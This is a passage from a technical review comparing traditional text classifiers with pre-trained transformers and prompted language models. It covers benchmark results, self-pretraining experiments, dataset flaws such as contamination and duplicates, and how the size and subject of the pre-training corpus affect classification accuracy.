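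Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT with the standard method. On one of the two human rights datasets it scored 61.9, compared with 64.0 for their simplest SVM and 71.2 in the published results. BERT processes only the first 512 tokens of a text by default, and these cases are long. The earlier researchers had cut each case into up to 64 segments, run BERT on each one and combined the results with another transformer. When Lin and colleagues did the same, they reproduced the higher score. Without the SVM's result, a user could easily have accepted 61.9 as the best BERT could do.

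The SVM also improved, from 64.0 to 68.6 on that dataset, when the score at which it assigns each label was adjusted. This cut BERT's published lead from 7.2 points to 2.6. Training the SVM took a minute, while training BERT took about five hours, including the search for good settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that linear methods do well on these datasets because the documents are long enough for word counts to be informative, which fits the results of Cunha and colleagues.

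Scherp and colleagues, whose review now covers methods published up to May 2026, find a similar pattern in accuracy on standard train-test splits. On film-review sentences, the best SVM scores 77.4% and the pre-trained model DeBERTa 90.0%. On the eight largest topics in a Reuters news collection, the best SVM scores 97.5% and DeBERTa 98.3%.

Scores copied from other papers can be unreliable. Published accuracies for the same BERT model on the same medical abstracts range from 60.5 to 73.5. On the film-review sentences, BERT scored 76.1 in one paper, which is below the SVM's score, but 86.9 in Scherp and colleagues' tests. They attribute such differences mainly to poor choices of learning rate and similar settings. On 20 Newsgroups, other teams scored 84.5 and 85.3 with the low learning rate that Wahba and colleagues used, while Scherp and colleagues' best run, at a higher rate, scored 87.3.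 Wahba and colleagues may therefore have underestimated their pre-trained models.

### Prompted models

The comparisons so far use fine-tuned pre-trained models. Large language models can now also label texts from a description of the task, without training on labelled examples. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches with naive Bayes, a traditional classifier that combines the probabilities of a text's words under each class. The table gives percentage accuracy. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and Qwen is a family of models from Alibaba.

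| Classifier | Amazon reviews, 2 classes | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on TF-IDF | 88.2 | 89.1 | 71.2 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 93.5 | 90.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 93.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen, 27 billion, prompted | 97.8 | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen, 397 billion, prompted | 98.0 | 84.8 | 66.4 |

In sentiment classification, a prompted model with no labelled examples beats a traditional classifier trained on 10,000. In topic classification, the two roughly tie, and larger models do no better. Three other models of up to a trillion parameters also failed to beat naive Bayes on AG News. Sada and colleagues conclude that naive Bayes is the best choice for most users who have labelled data and limited computing resources. However, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model is more accurate than naive Bayes on all three datasets.

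They suspect that the Amazon result is partly memorisation, since the reviews have been public for years. They repeated the experiment on financial news labelled bearish, bullish or neutral, which they consider less likely to be contaminated. Naive Bayes scored 81.7 and the prompted 27-billion-parameter model 73.0. This is weak evidence of contamination, because Naive Bayes had learned from labelled examples how the annotators used "neutral" and the prompted model had not. The prompted model's low score on financial news also doesn't show that its Amazon score was inflated.

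*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) supports this alternative explanation. Šuppa and Kopčan took 46 test sets from recent papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option in a question. Without any labelled examples, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of the 46, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's labels. In 18 of the 34 cases where Jev fell short, they judged the main cause to be that annotators followed a convention the label's name doesn't reveal. In one dataset of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for praise of hate groups. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave similar results. The study is evidence about the value of labels, but it doesn't measure the lead over traditional methods because it included no word-count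 classifier.

Prompted language models can do much worse than classifiers based on word counts. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) compares methods for sorting software bug reports into four levels of severity. Prompted versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 reached macro-F1 scores of 0.305 and 0.321, while six TF-IDF classifiers scored between 0.430 and 0.489. Fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 0.526, statistically tied with a much smaller fine-tuned relative of RoBERTa at 0.518. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 were already old by 2026, which may partly explain the low prompted scores, but severity also depends on local conventions, which are hard to convey in a prompt.

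### Dataset flaws and the case of 20 Newsgroups

The traditional classifiers' best-known success, 20 Newsgroups, depends heavily on how researchers prepare the data.

| Study | Preparation | Traditional | BERT or DistilBERT | Lead of pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahba and colleagues | Headers, footers and quotes kept | 93 | 92 | −1 |
| Cunha and colleagues | Ten-part cross-validation | 89.8 | 85.4 | −4.4 |
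| Scherp and colleagues | Standard split by date | 83.4 | 87.2 | +3.8 |
| Sada and colleagues | Headers and footers removed | 71.2 | 67.2 | −4.0 |

The measures differ slightly (F1, macro-F1 and accuracy), but not by enough to explain a range of 22 points for the traditional classifiers. Headers account for some of the range, because they can contain addresses and subject lines that directly indicate the right group. When Wahba and colleagues removed headers, footers and quotes, their SVM's score dropped by 15%. They don't give a matching figure for BERT.

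The split probably matters too. A random split can put two posts from one discussion on opposite sides, so a classifier can label the test post by recognizing names and repeated phrases. When the split is by date, with the test posts later than the training posts, BERT wins. But the split can't be the whole explanation, because Sada and colleagues removed the headers and footers and used training and test sets of the same size as the dated split, and naive Bayes still won, though only against DistilBERT.

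Kanatov and colleagues found that 8% of the test texts in their bug-report data were exact copies of training texts. Removing the copies lowered the TF-IDF classifiers' scores by up to 0.031 but barely changed the large language models' scores. The traditional classifiers had gained more from the duplicates, which made the pre-trained models' lead look smaller than it was.

Some flaws in a dataset can help every classifier and so hide the differences between them. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, found that logistic regression could identify sensitive US diplomatic cables with an F1 of 99.0 when the text still contained markers such as "(C)" for confidential. On a cleaned sample, logistic regression scored 86.8, an SVM 87.0, RoBERTa 86.5 and BERT 89.3. The size of BERT's lead is uncertain.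 In the paper's table, BERT's accuracy is 2.8 points higher than the SVM's, which falls outside the paper's confidence interval of 3.6 to 5.1 points for that difference.

### Which causes fit the pattern

The difference between short and long texts gives some indication of where the lead comes from, although it doesn't settle the matter.

The difference in architecture fits this pattern fairly well. A 19-word sentence gives a classifier that counts words little evidence, and one "not" can reverse the sentence's meaning. A 200-word abstract usually repeats its subject in several ways, so word order matters less. On film-review sentences, the scores that Scherp and colleagues collected range from 77.3 to 81.5 for neural networks that read words in order but start from static word vectors, compared with 77.4 for the best SVM and 86.6 for BERT. Word order and static vectors together account for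 no more than about four points of BERT's nine-point lead over the SVM. These networks are not transformers, though, and a transformer without pre-training might score higher or lower.

Knowledge from the pre-training corpus could also explain these results. A classifier that hasn't learned the only informative word in a short review can only guess, while a long article offers other clues. The small gap on AG News is consistent with this, because a traditional classifier can learn most of the words it needs from the 127,600 labelled articles. But static vectors, which also come from a large corpus, don't help by themselves. In Scherp and colleagues' table, a simple network that ignores word order does slightly worse on film reviews with GloVe vectors than with TF-IDF, and seven points worse on 20 Newsgroups. Any benefit BERT gets from its corpus must therefore involve more than information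 about which words are similar.

Contamination is less likely to be the main cause of the pre-trained models' lead. The posts in 20 Newsgroups have been public for decades, yet RoBERTa, with its large web corpus, trails the SVM there in Cunha and colleagues' results. On the nine short-text datasets, BERT, which was trained only on books and Wikipedia, leads the SVM by 10.9 points, most of RoBERTa's 14.6-point lead. Wikipedia quotes film critics, so BERT's corpus could have included a few test sentences, but they seem unlikely to have produced a lead of that size. Contamination could still account for some of the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, or for part of the large models' scores.

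The pattern of results provides the least evidence about the pre-training objective, because an objective that only made networks easier to train could help on any of these tasks. Comparing the pre-trained models with one another doesn't isolate the objective's effect either, because they also differ in corpus, size and training time. Separating the effects of the objective and the corpus would require a transformer trained with the same fill-in-the-blank objective but without the large corpus, and none of these comparisons includes one.

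## Pre-training without a large outside corpus

Krishna and colleagues pre-trained transformers without a large corpus, using a method called self-pretraining. They start a network from random weights, pre-train it on the training texts of one benchmark without the labels, and then fine-tune it on the same texts with the labels. This method uses a standard pre-training objective, but only text that would also be available to a traditional classifier.

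### Results on ten benchmarks

Most of the experiments use ELECTRA-small, a transformer with 14 million parameters. Its pre-training differs slightly from BERT's. One network fills in the blanks, and a second learns to tell which of the filled-in words are wrong. Krishna and colleagues then discard the first network and fine-tune the second.

They measure the benefit of self-pretraining as a share of what standard pre-training on books and Wikipedia adds to a network with random weights:

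benefit = (self − random) / (standard − random)

For AG News, this is (94.34 − 91.75)/(93.72 − 91.75), or about 131%. A value of 100% means that pre-training on the benchmark's own text helped as much as pre-training on the 13 GB of books and Wikipedia. The table also includes a control model pre-trained on a random sample of Wikipedia as large as the benchmark's training text.

| Dataset and task | Training text (MB) | Random weights | Self-pretrained | Wikipedia sample | Books and Wikipedia | Benefit |
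|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic | 27 | 91.75 | 94.34 | 93.51 | 93.72 | 131% |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 43 | 82.93 | 90.66 | 89.16 | 90.34 | 104% |
| Jigsaw, toxic comments | 59 | 97.83 | 98.49 | 98.35 | 98.53 | 95% |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 65 | 65.49 | 78.39 | 78.64 | 82.29 | 77% |
| Sentiment140, tweets | 114 | 63.75 | 67.04 | 65.52 | 66.95 | 103% |
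| PAWS, paraphrases | 139 | 50.00 | 97.53 | 97.42 | 97.30 | 100% |
| DBPedia14, topic | 151 | 98.59 | 99.22 | 99.18 | 99.11 | 121% |
| Discovery, linking words | 293 | 17.00 | 22.38 | 22.47 | 24.55 | 71% |
| Yahoo Answers, topic | 461 | 61.94 | 65.26 | 64.37 | 64.55 | 127% |
| Amazon, sentiment | 1,427 | 93.86 | 96.27 | 95.82 | 96.13 | 106% |

The scores are percentage accuracy, except for Jigsaw, which uses a ranking measure, and Sentiment140, which uses a correlation multiplied by 100. Self-pretraining beat standard pre-training on seven of the ten datasets, with an average benefit of 104%. The clear exceptions are MNLI and Discovery, where the classifier must determine how two sentences relate.

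The percentages make small differences look large. The 131% on AG News is a lead of 0.62 points, and the 121% on DBPedia14 is a lead of 0.11 points. Most of these results are more fairly called ties, which is still remarkable because one network was pre-trained on up to 500 times as much text as the other.

Krishna and colleagues repeated the comparison with RoBERTa-base, which has 110 million parameters. Self-pretraining gave more than 85% of the benefit of standard pre-training on nine datasets and outperformed it on five. The highest figure, 338% on Sentiment140, is mostly due to the small gain from standard pre-training there (3.5 points).

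The results also show that a network can score this well without contamination, because a self-pretrained network has no outside corpus that could have contained the test texts. The standard network did no better on DBPedia14 and PAWS, although their texts come from Wikipedia. It may still have gained from any overlap, since that gain could have made up for a corpus that was otherwise less suitable.

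Self-pretraining needs less text, but not less computing time. Each ELECTRA run processed about 16 billion tokens. AG News probably contains around six million tokens, so pre-training on it must have repeated the dataset more than 2,000 times.

### How much the choice of text matters

The Wikipedia samples gave about 85% of the benefit of the full corpus, averaged over the ten datasets. On AG News, just 27 MB of Wikipedia gave 89% of the benefit. For these tasks, most of the gain from standard pre-training therefore requires only a modest amount of ordinary English. The task's own text worked better than Wikipedia on eight of the ten datasets and raised the average benefit by about 19 percentage points.

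Pre-training on one benchmark and fine-tuning on another gave more than half the benefit of standard pre-training in 88% of cases. The network pre-trained on Yahoo Answers was the most versatile, averaging 90% of that benefit across the datasets, while the one pre-trained on PAWS averaged 64%.

Pre-training on more text did not always give better results. Krishna and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on GLUE, a collection of language tests that mostly involve pairs of sentences. Networks that started from random weights scored 53.2, and those with standard pre-training scored 79.4. Networks pre-trained on AG News scored 74.3, but those pre-trained on Amazon reviews, which contain over 50 times as much text, scored only 66.1.

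The arrangement of the text can matter too. In the MNLI data, related sentences come in pairs. When Krishna and colleagues put all the sentences in random order before pre-training, the GLUE score fell from 78.3 to 62.8. Some of the benefit of pre-training on a benchmark's text may therefore come from how the benchmark's creators arranged it.

Another experiment tests whether it helps to pre-train on exactly the texts that later appear with labels. Krishna and colleagues split four training sets into random halves, pre-trained on one half, and fine-tuned on either the same half or the other. On MNLI, the networks that used the same half twice scored 76.0 and 75.1, while those that used different halves scored 76.4 and 75.9. The other three datasets showed no consistent advantage for identical text either. (Whether it helps to pre-train on the unlabelled *test* text is a separate question,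 which *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) examines on 25 tasks.)

In the same experiment, networks pre-trained on one half of QQP scored about four points higher than those pre-trained on the other, whichever half they were fine-tuned on. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that the pre-training data matters more than the fine-tuning data. But the data was split at random, so luck in the pre-training runs seems at least as likely an explanation. If so, many of the gaps in the table above are too small to interpret.

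Networks with similar scores can still make different mistakes. Krishna and colleagues counted the test examples that exactly one of two networks got right. On MNLI, this was 6.9% for two fine-tuned copies of the self-pretrained network, 6.4% for two copies of the standard one, and 14.8% for one of each. The pattern is weaker on AG News, at 1.8%, 3.5% and 4.0% in the same order. These results suggest that the two kinds of pre-training lead to different rules for classifying text. However, two copies of one network share their pre-trained weights, so they would tend to agree anyway. Two separately self-pretrained networks would have been a better comparison.

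### Transformers without pre-training

The scores from random weights give some idea of what the architecture contributes by itself. On AG News, the randomly initialised ELECTRA scores 91.75%, almost the same as the 91.8 that Cunha and colleagues report for a linear SVM. The metrics and data splits differ, so this only suggests that a transformer's architecture adds little on that task.

Word order can help more with short texts. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a randomly initialised RoBERTa scored 82.0% on the film-review sentences of SST-2, and a pre-trained one scored 93.8%. The SVM in Cunha and colleagues' study scored 78.9 on a version of the same data. If these numbers are roughly comparable, architecture accounts for about three of the 15 points between the SVM and the pre-trained RoBERTa.

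On some tasks, the randomly initialised networks learned nothing. ELECTRA scored exactly 50% on PAWS, which has two classes, and RoBERTa scored 32% on MNLI, which has three. Both architectures can represent word order, but training on the labels alone did not teach the networks to use that capacity. Both did far better after self-pretraining.

*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) found the same problem in an unusually hard version of IMDb, in which the network reads film reviews one character at a time. A transformer trained only on the labels had scored 64.3%, while one of comparable size scored 89.3% with self-pretraining. A larger transformer with a better way of representing position improved from 79.1% to 91.0% with self-pretraining. In a separate check, self-pretraining still gave significant gains when both methods used the same amount of computation.

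These scores are less impressive next to the 89.9% that González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán reported for an SVM on IMDb, although the SVM took whole words as input. Self-pretraining lifted the character-level transformer from a very poor classifier to about the level of a traditional one. Amos and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia, a language model pre-trained on a large text corpus, and it scored only 83.4%. Pythia had been pre-trained on word fragments and had to adapt to single characters, so its score isn't a fair test of pre-training on a large corpus.

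### Why the objective helps

Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) repeated the IMDb experiment in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, got very similar results, and looked for the cause. The transformer trained on labels alone scored 65% whether or not they froze all its attention weights at their random starting values. Label training had evidently made almost no use of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions.

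In small one-layer networks that classify images, the gain could be traced to the weights that determine where attention goes. Self-pretraining raised accuracy from 48.6% to 60.3%. A network that started with copies of only those pretrained weights, and random values for the rest, reached 60.7% after training on labels.

They also give a mathematical reason, for a simplified transformer. At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, so the output at every position is roughly the average of all the tokens. The classifier then averages these outputs across positions. Suppose each position's attention shifts slightly from distant tokens to its neighbours. If every token gains as much weight at some positions as it loses at others, the overall average stays the same. To a first approximation, the classification loss doesn't change, so training on the labels doesn't encourage this shift.

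The fill-in loss does change, because it compares the output at each position with the token that belongs there. Let Δᵢⱼ be the proposed change in the attention score from position i to position j, measured relative to the average change for position i. Let Cᵢⱼ measure how closely the tokens at the two positions tend to be related, and let L be the number of tokens. The slope of the fill-in loss is then

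−(1/L²) Σ Δᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

with the sum taken over all pairs of positions. The slope is negative when attention shifts towards related tokens, so pre-training pushes the network that way. Neighbouring tokens are usually related, and Coser and colleagues did find that self-pretrained networks attended mostly to nearby positions.

This is a plausible account of how an objective could help without any outside knowledge. Some of the gains remained when they pre-trained on a different dataset. But their most detailed experiments are on images, and they ran the text experiments only once. The proof also assumes a classifier that averages over all positions, whereas Krishna and colleagues' classifiers use the vector of one special token. The account may explain part of the benefit in ELECTRA and RoBERTa, but nobody has shown that it does.

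### Shuffled words

A second way to separate the effects of the objective and the corpus is to keep the large corpus but damage its text. Sinha and colleagues pre-trained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence, then fine-tuned it on benchmarks with normal word order. The table shows percentage accuracy on three of these benchmarks. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning.

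| Pre-training text | SST-2, film-review sentences | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Sentences shuffled, with some four-word groups intact | 92.5 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Sentences shuffled word by word | 90.4 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 83.2 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| None (random weights) | 82.0 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Shuffling every word lowered performance by only 3.3 points on average. The network had clearly lost some grammar, since it chose correctly between singular and plural verb forms 59% of the time, compared with 91% for the normal network. The small drop in performance despite this loss undermines the claim that classifiers need the grammar in their pre-training text, at least if they can learn word order during fine-tuning.

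The gain from pre-training on shuffled text is consistent with the claim that pre-trained models need the text. A shuffled review still has "dreadful" in the same sentence as "boring" and "script", so the network can learn which words go together. When Sinha and colleagues removed that information too, by drawing words at random according to their frequency, most of the gain disappeared, even though the objective and the amount of text were the same. Filling in blanks seems to help only if the surrounding words carry information about the missing one.

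Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that the shuffling was incomplete. Sinha and colleagues moved whole words before splitting them into fragments, so the fragments of a long word stayed in order. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. A simple probe using the shuffled model's vectors correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for a model with no information about position.

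Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the models on harder tasks, such as deciding whether "he" refers to Sid or Mark in a sentence about both. On the tasks that depend most on context, shuffling lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. Topic and sentiment classification rarely require that kind of inference, so the original finding probably holds for them.

### Artificial symbols

Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, pre-trained small RoBERTa models on sequences of numbers instead of text. They then assigned each number to an arbitrary English token and fine-tuned the models on six GLUE tasks. In one dataset, every number had a matching copy elsewhere in its sequence. Pre-training on this dataset raised the average score by 14.5 points, compared with 20.5 for English Wikipedia and 14.7 for text in Kannada, an Indian language. Pre-training on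 sequences of unrelated random numbers did not raise the score.

The average is misleading for text classification because five of the six tasks compare two texts. On the sixth, SST-2, pre-training on the matching numbers lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while pre-training on English raised it by 4.3. None of the artificial datasets raised SST-2 accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

A likely reason is that a network trained to find matching numbers can also find matching words, which is a useful shortcut for comparing two texts. Chiang and Lee tested for this shortcut in a task of judging whether a passage answers a question, replacing the passage with the question itself. A network pre-trained on numbers nested like pairs of brackets scored 79.4% on the normal test but 1.0% on the altered one, so its normal score greatly overstated its ability. The network pre-trained on English scored 64.8%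 on the altered test.

Later studies use artificial data as a short warm-up before ordinary text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, first trained a one-billion-parameter language model on strings of matching brackets. The model then reached the same prediction loss as one without the warm-up, with 33% fewer tokens in total. In smaller models, a warm-up on random strings made the loss worse, and too much training on brackets was also harmful.

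*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used warm-up data from simple procedures, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. Adding 0.1% to 0.3% of this data improved later training on natural language and code. On a large web corpus, a model with a warm-up could match the usual loss with 55% of the text. On small artificial tasks, the gain disappeared when Jiang and colleagues scrambled the sequences. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, so the warm-up had done more than set the weights to a suitable size.

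The benefits can depend on the exact task and when it is used. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to track a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. This improved answers to questions that require several linked steps by up to 3.9 points, even though prediction loss hardly changed. Tracking a queue, where the first item added is the first removed, gave no such gain, and neither did training on the stack task after the ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which covers several languages, concludes that a warm-up of this general kind doesn't always help.

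This research strengthens the case that pre-training can prepare a network for language without teaching it any. It does much less to explain why pre-trained models outperform traditional classifiers. The warm-up studies mainly measure prediction loss, grammar and question answering, and they all go on to train on ordinary text. In the one direct test on sentiment, Chiang and Lee found almost no benefit from pre-training on symbols alone.

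### Larger models, fewer labels and new sources

Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test large models or corpora of hundreds of gigabytes. Their RoBERTa experiments may also understate the benefit of pre-training on books and Wikipedia, because they used the same number of updates as Sinha and colleagues but batches about a sixteenth of the size. Their standard network scored 80.9% on MNLI, while Sinha and colleagues got 86.1% from the same architecture and essentially the same corpus. Longer training might also have improved the self-pretrained network, but that network had far less text left to learn from.

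The choice of tasks also favours self-pretraining. On AG News, DBPedia14, Yahoo Answers and Amazon, standard pre-training scored less than three points higher than starting from random weights, so a large corpus could account for only a small gain. The ten main datasets do not include SST-2, where standard pre-training added nearly 12 points in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

Self-pretraining did worse outside those ten. On SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, it gave 78% of the standard benefit for both architectures. On SWAG, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene, RoBERTa scored 45.2% with self-pretraining and 70.4% with books and Wikipedia. Self-pretraining therefore gave RoBERTa 41% of the standard benefit on SWAG, and it gave 40% on finding names in text.

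The most serious limitation for ordinary users is the number of labelled examples. Even AG News, the smallest of the ten datasets in megabytes, has over 100,000 labelled articles. If a labelled set is small, self-pretraining can't make up for words that the set lacks, such as "appalling". A large collection of unlabelled reviews could supply them, but Krishna and colleagues pre-trained only on texts that also had labels.

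Amos and colleagues trained S4, a type of network without attention, on random subsets of the IMDb reviews and of an image dataset. The relative gain from self-pretraining grew as the data shrank, reaching 30%. So the pre-training objective is still useful with less data, perhaps even more so. They didn't compare self-pretraining with pre-training on a large corpus in that experiment, so a large corpus might have helped even more.

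Self-pretraining is not an option without labelled examples, and Krishna and colleagues accept that the success of prompted language models suggests they draw on knowledge from the pre-training corpus.

Their results also can't show whether a self-pretrained classifier would match one pre-trained on a large outside corpus when the text comes from a new source, because each of the ten test sets comes from the same source as its training set. The experiments that pre-train on one dataset and fine-tune on another don't test this either, because the network gets labelled examples from the new dataset before the test.

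*Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) suggests that a network trained without a large outside corpus can nearly match a pre-trained one on the kind of text it was trained on, but do much worse on other text. The study trains networks to produce similar vectors for two excerpts from the same text. A BERT-sized network that started from random weights and trained on a dataset's own text came within 2.6 points, on average, of a pre-trained network on that dataset. But after training on text from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it fell 18.9 points behind on a general collection of language tasks, while a table of token vectors with no transformer fell only 13.4 points behind. The collection left out classification tasks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to classifiers.

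## Changing the size, subject, age and quality of the corpus

Self-pretraining uses no outside corpus. Other researchers keep an outside corpus, vary its size, subject, age or quality, and measure the effect on later tasks. If a corpus helps mainly by teaching general representations, the subject and age of its text should matter little, as long as there is plenty of it.

### Larger and cleaner corpora

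In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) compared French models of three designs, all pre-trained on the same 275 billion tokens of mostly web text. RoBERTa, the oldest design, learns by filling in blanks, as does ModernBERT, a faster redesign from 2024. DeBERTaV3 represents a word's content separately from its position and, like ELECTRA, learns to spot replaced words. Antoun and colleagues also trained a second ModernBERT on a trillion-token corpus with duplicates and low-quality pages removed.

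The table gives percentage accuracy. In XNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Design | Corpus | Amazon reviews | Paraphrases | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 275 billion tokens | 95.07 | 92.00 | 81.75 |
| ModernBERT | 275 billion tokens | 95.18 | 92.79 | 83.28 |
| ModernBERT | 1 trillion tokens, filtered | 95.04 | 92.55 | 83.66 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 275 billion tokens | 95.63 | 93.06 | 84.82 |

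The larger, cleaner corpus made almost no difference to accuracy, which fell slightly on two tasks and rose by 0.38 points on XNLI. All three changes are within the variation between fine-tuning runs. Antoun and colleagues report in their text a small gain on reviews from the filtered corpus, but their table shows a small loss. Switching from ModernBERT to DeBERTaV3 on the same corpus added 1.54 points on XNLI, even though DeBERTaV3 had trained on that corpus only once and ModernBERT more than three times.

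This experiment changed size and quality together, so it can't separate their effects. It also used the same total of a trillion training tokens for each ModernBERT, so it compares fresh text with repeated text and doesn't show whether longer training would help.

Antoun and colleagues suggest that extra text may bring diminishing returns beyond some point, or that the benchmarks may be too saturated to show an improvement. Saturation is plausible for the reviews, where every model scores above 95%, but it is a poor explanation for XNLI, where a different design raised the score by another 1.5 points.

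In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) provide better evidence for diminishing returns. They trained fill-in-the-blank models on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and fine-tuned copies saved during training. Scores on GLUE, the collection of mostly sentence-pair tasks, stopped rising after one or two trillion tokens, although the prediction loss kept falling. Higher GLUE scores were still possible, since hiding 6% of the tokens instead of 30% raised the score from 88.3 to 89.5.

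The smallest corpus in each study is far larger than BERT's 3.3 billion words, so neither study shows that a corpus of BERT's size is large enough. The plateau may also be specific to models trained to fill in blanks. When Park and colleagues trained models to answer multiple-choice questions, a next-word model kept improving with more pre-training, while their own model levelled off. A larger, more varied corpus could still help on text from new sources, where Hendrycks and colleagues found RoBERTa more robust than BERT.

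The size of the pre-training corpus matters more when labelled texts are scarce. *Tiny language models* (2025) reports tests of a six-layer BERT on DBPedia, the topic benchmark drawn from Wikipedia. With 40,000 labelled texts per class, pre-training added less than one percentage point. With 100 per class, the gain grew with the amount of Wikipedia text used for pre-training and reached 5.3 points.

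Vocabulary seems to be part of the reason, since a larger sample of Wikipedia is missing fewer of the task's tokens. When the researchers artificially increased the number of missing tokens in a sample of 20,000 texts, accuracy fell below that from a random sample of 5,000 and came close to the accuracy without pre-training. This experiment shows the same effect as the "appalling" example, although the test set had only 1,400 texts.

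### Subject and similarity

If missing words matter, a small corpus on the right subject might rival a large general one. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) pre-trained BERT-sized networks on seven small collections, from 56,000 words of short questions to 100 million words of online comments. They froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its vectors with 100 to 1,000 labelled examples. Krishna and colleagues had not tested self-pretraining with so few labels.

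The table gives scores averaged over the different numbers of labels. The film reviews and tweets use percentage accuracy, and the comments use F1.

| Task | Task's own text only | Books and Wikipedia | Books and Wikipedia, then task's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 84.1 | 81.4 | 87.1 |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | 71.9 | 71.8 | 77.5 |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 50.5 | 50.1 | 54.7 |

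Pre-training on the task's own text matched or beat pre-training on a corpus more than 100 times its size, at least after enough passes through the text. On IMDb, the network scored 61.7 after 40 passes through the reviews and 84.1 after 80. The larger corpus did better only for the collection of questions, which was probably too small.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni also continued BERT's pre-training on each of the seven collections and tested the results on nine tasks, including tasks from other collections. Some combinations did better than ordinary BERT and others did worse. To predict which, they measured n-gram coverage, where an n-gram is a word or a short sequence of words:

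coverage = |Nₜ ∩ N꜀| / |Nₜ|

Nₜ is the set of distinct n-grams in the task's text, and N꜀ is the set in the added corpus. If the task's text has 50,000 distinct n-grams and the added corpus contains 20,000 of them, coverage is 0.4. The rank correlation between coverage and improvement was 0.74, where 1 would mean that ranking the combinations by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by improvement.

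A larger corpus contains more distinct n-grams, so coverage partly measures size. A second measure, which compares how often each n-gram occurs and should depend less on size, had a correlation of 0.57. Similarity therefore predicts the benefit reasonably well, but probably less well than the first figure suggests.

### A linear model with the right text

Matching the corpus to the task's subject can help simpler models too. In *Go Simple and Pre-Train on Domain-Specific Corpora*, Edwards, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with fastText, a linear classifier that averages word vectors. They gave fastText either general vectors from a web crawl or domain vectors. The domain vectors came from a separate collection of tweets for the two Twitter tasks and from the benchmark's training texts for the other three. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the five datasets.

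| Labelled examples | Logistic regression on word counts | fastText, general vectors | fastText, domain vectors | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 52.8 | 25.7 |
| 1,000 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 58.0 | 54.3 |
| 5,000 | 55.0 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 62.4 |
| All | 57.9 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 68.0 |

With 200 labels, the classifier scored almost 12 points higher with domain vectors than with general ones, which did worse than plain word counts. BERT overtook the domain vectors somewhere between 2,000 and 5,000 labels. The comparison gives fastText a large supply of unlabelled text from the right source, an advantage many users would also have. On AG News, for example, the classifier with 200 labels used vectors trained on all of the roughly 115,000 training articles.

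But BERT's score of 25.7 is suspiciously low. On IMDb, Edwards and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 200 reviews and got 54.3, hardly better than guessing. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni's simple classifier averaged 81.4 using frozen BERT vectors and 100 to 1,000 reviews. FastText also scored 81.4 with domain vectors and 200 reviews. Apparently, BERT's vectors already contained the information needed to classify the reviews, but four passes over 200 examples were too few to make use of it.

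*Domain Adaptation for Sparse-Data Settings* (2022) reports that plain word counts still beat domain-adapted word vectors when data is sparse.

How much BERT gained from a matching corpus depended on the task. When all the labelled training data was used, pre-training on tweets raised macro-F1 from 28 to 38 for predicting a tweet's emoji, but only from 60 to 61 for classifying its sentiment.

### When a matching subject isn't enough

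A corpus can match a task's subject without resembling its text. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (2026) tested models on predicting depressive symptoms from essays that people had written as children. BioBERT and Clinical-BERT, which are pre-trained on medical text, did worse than ordinary BERT. The outcome is medical, but children's essays presumably have little in common with research abstracts or hospital notes. Further pre-training on the essays raised the scores of all seven models tested, though none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

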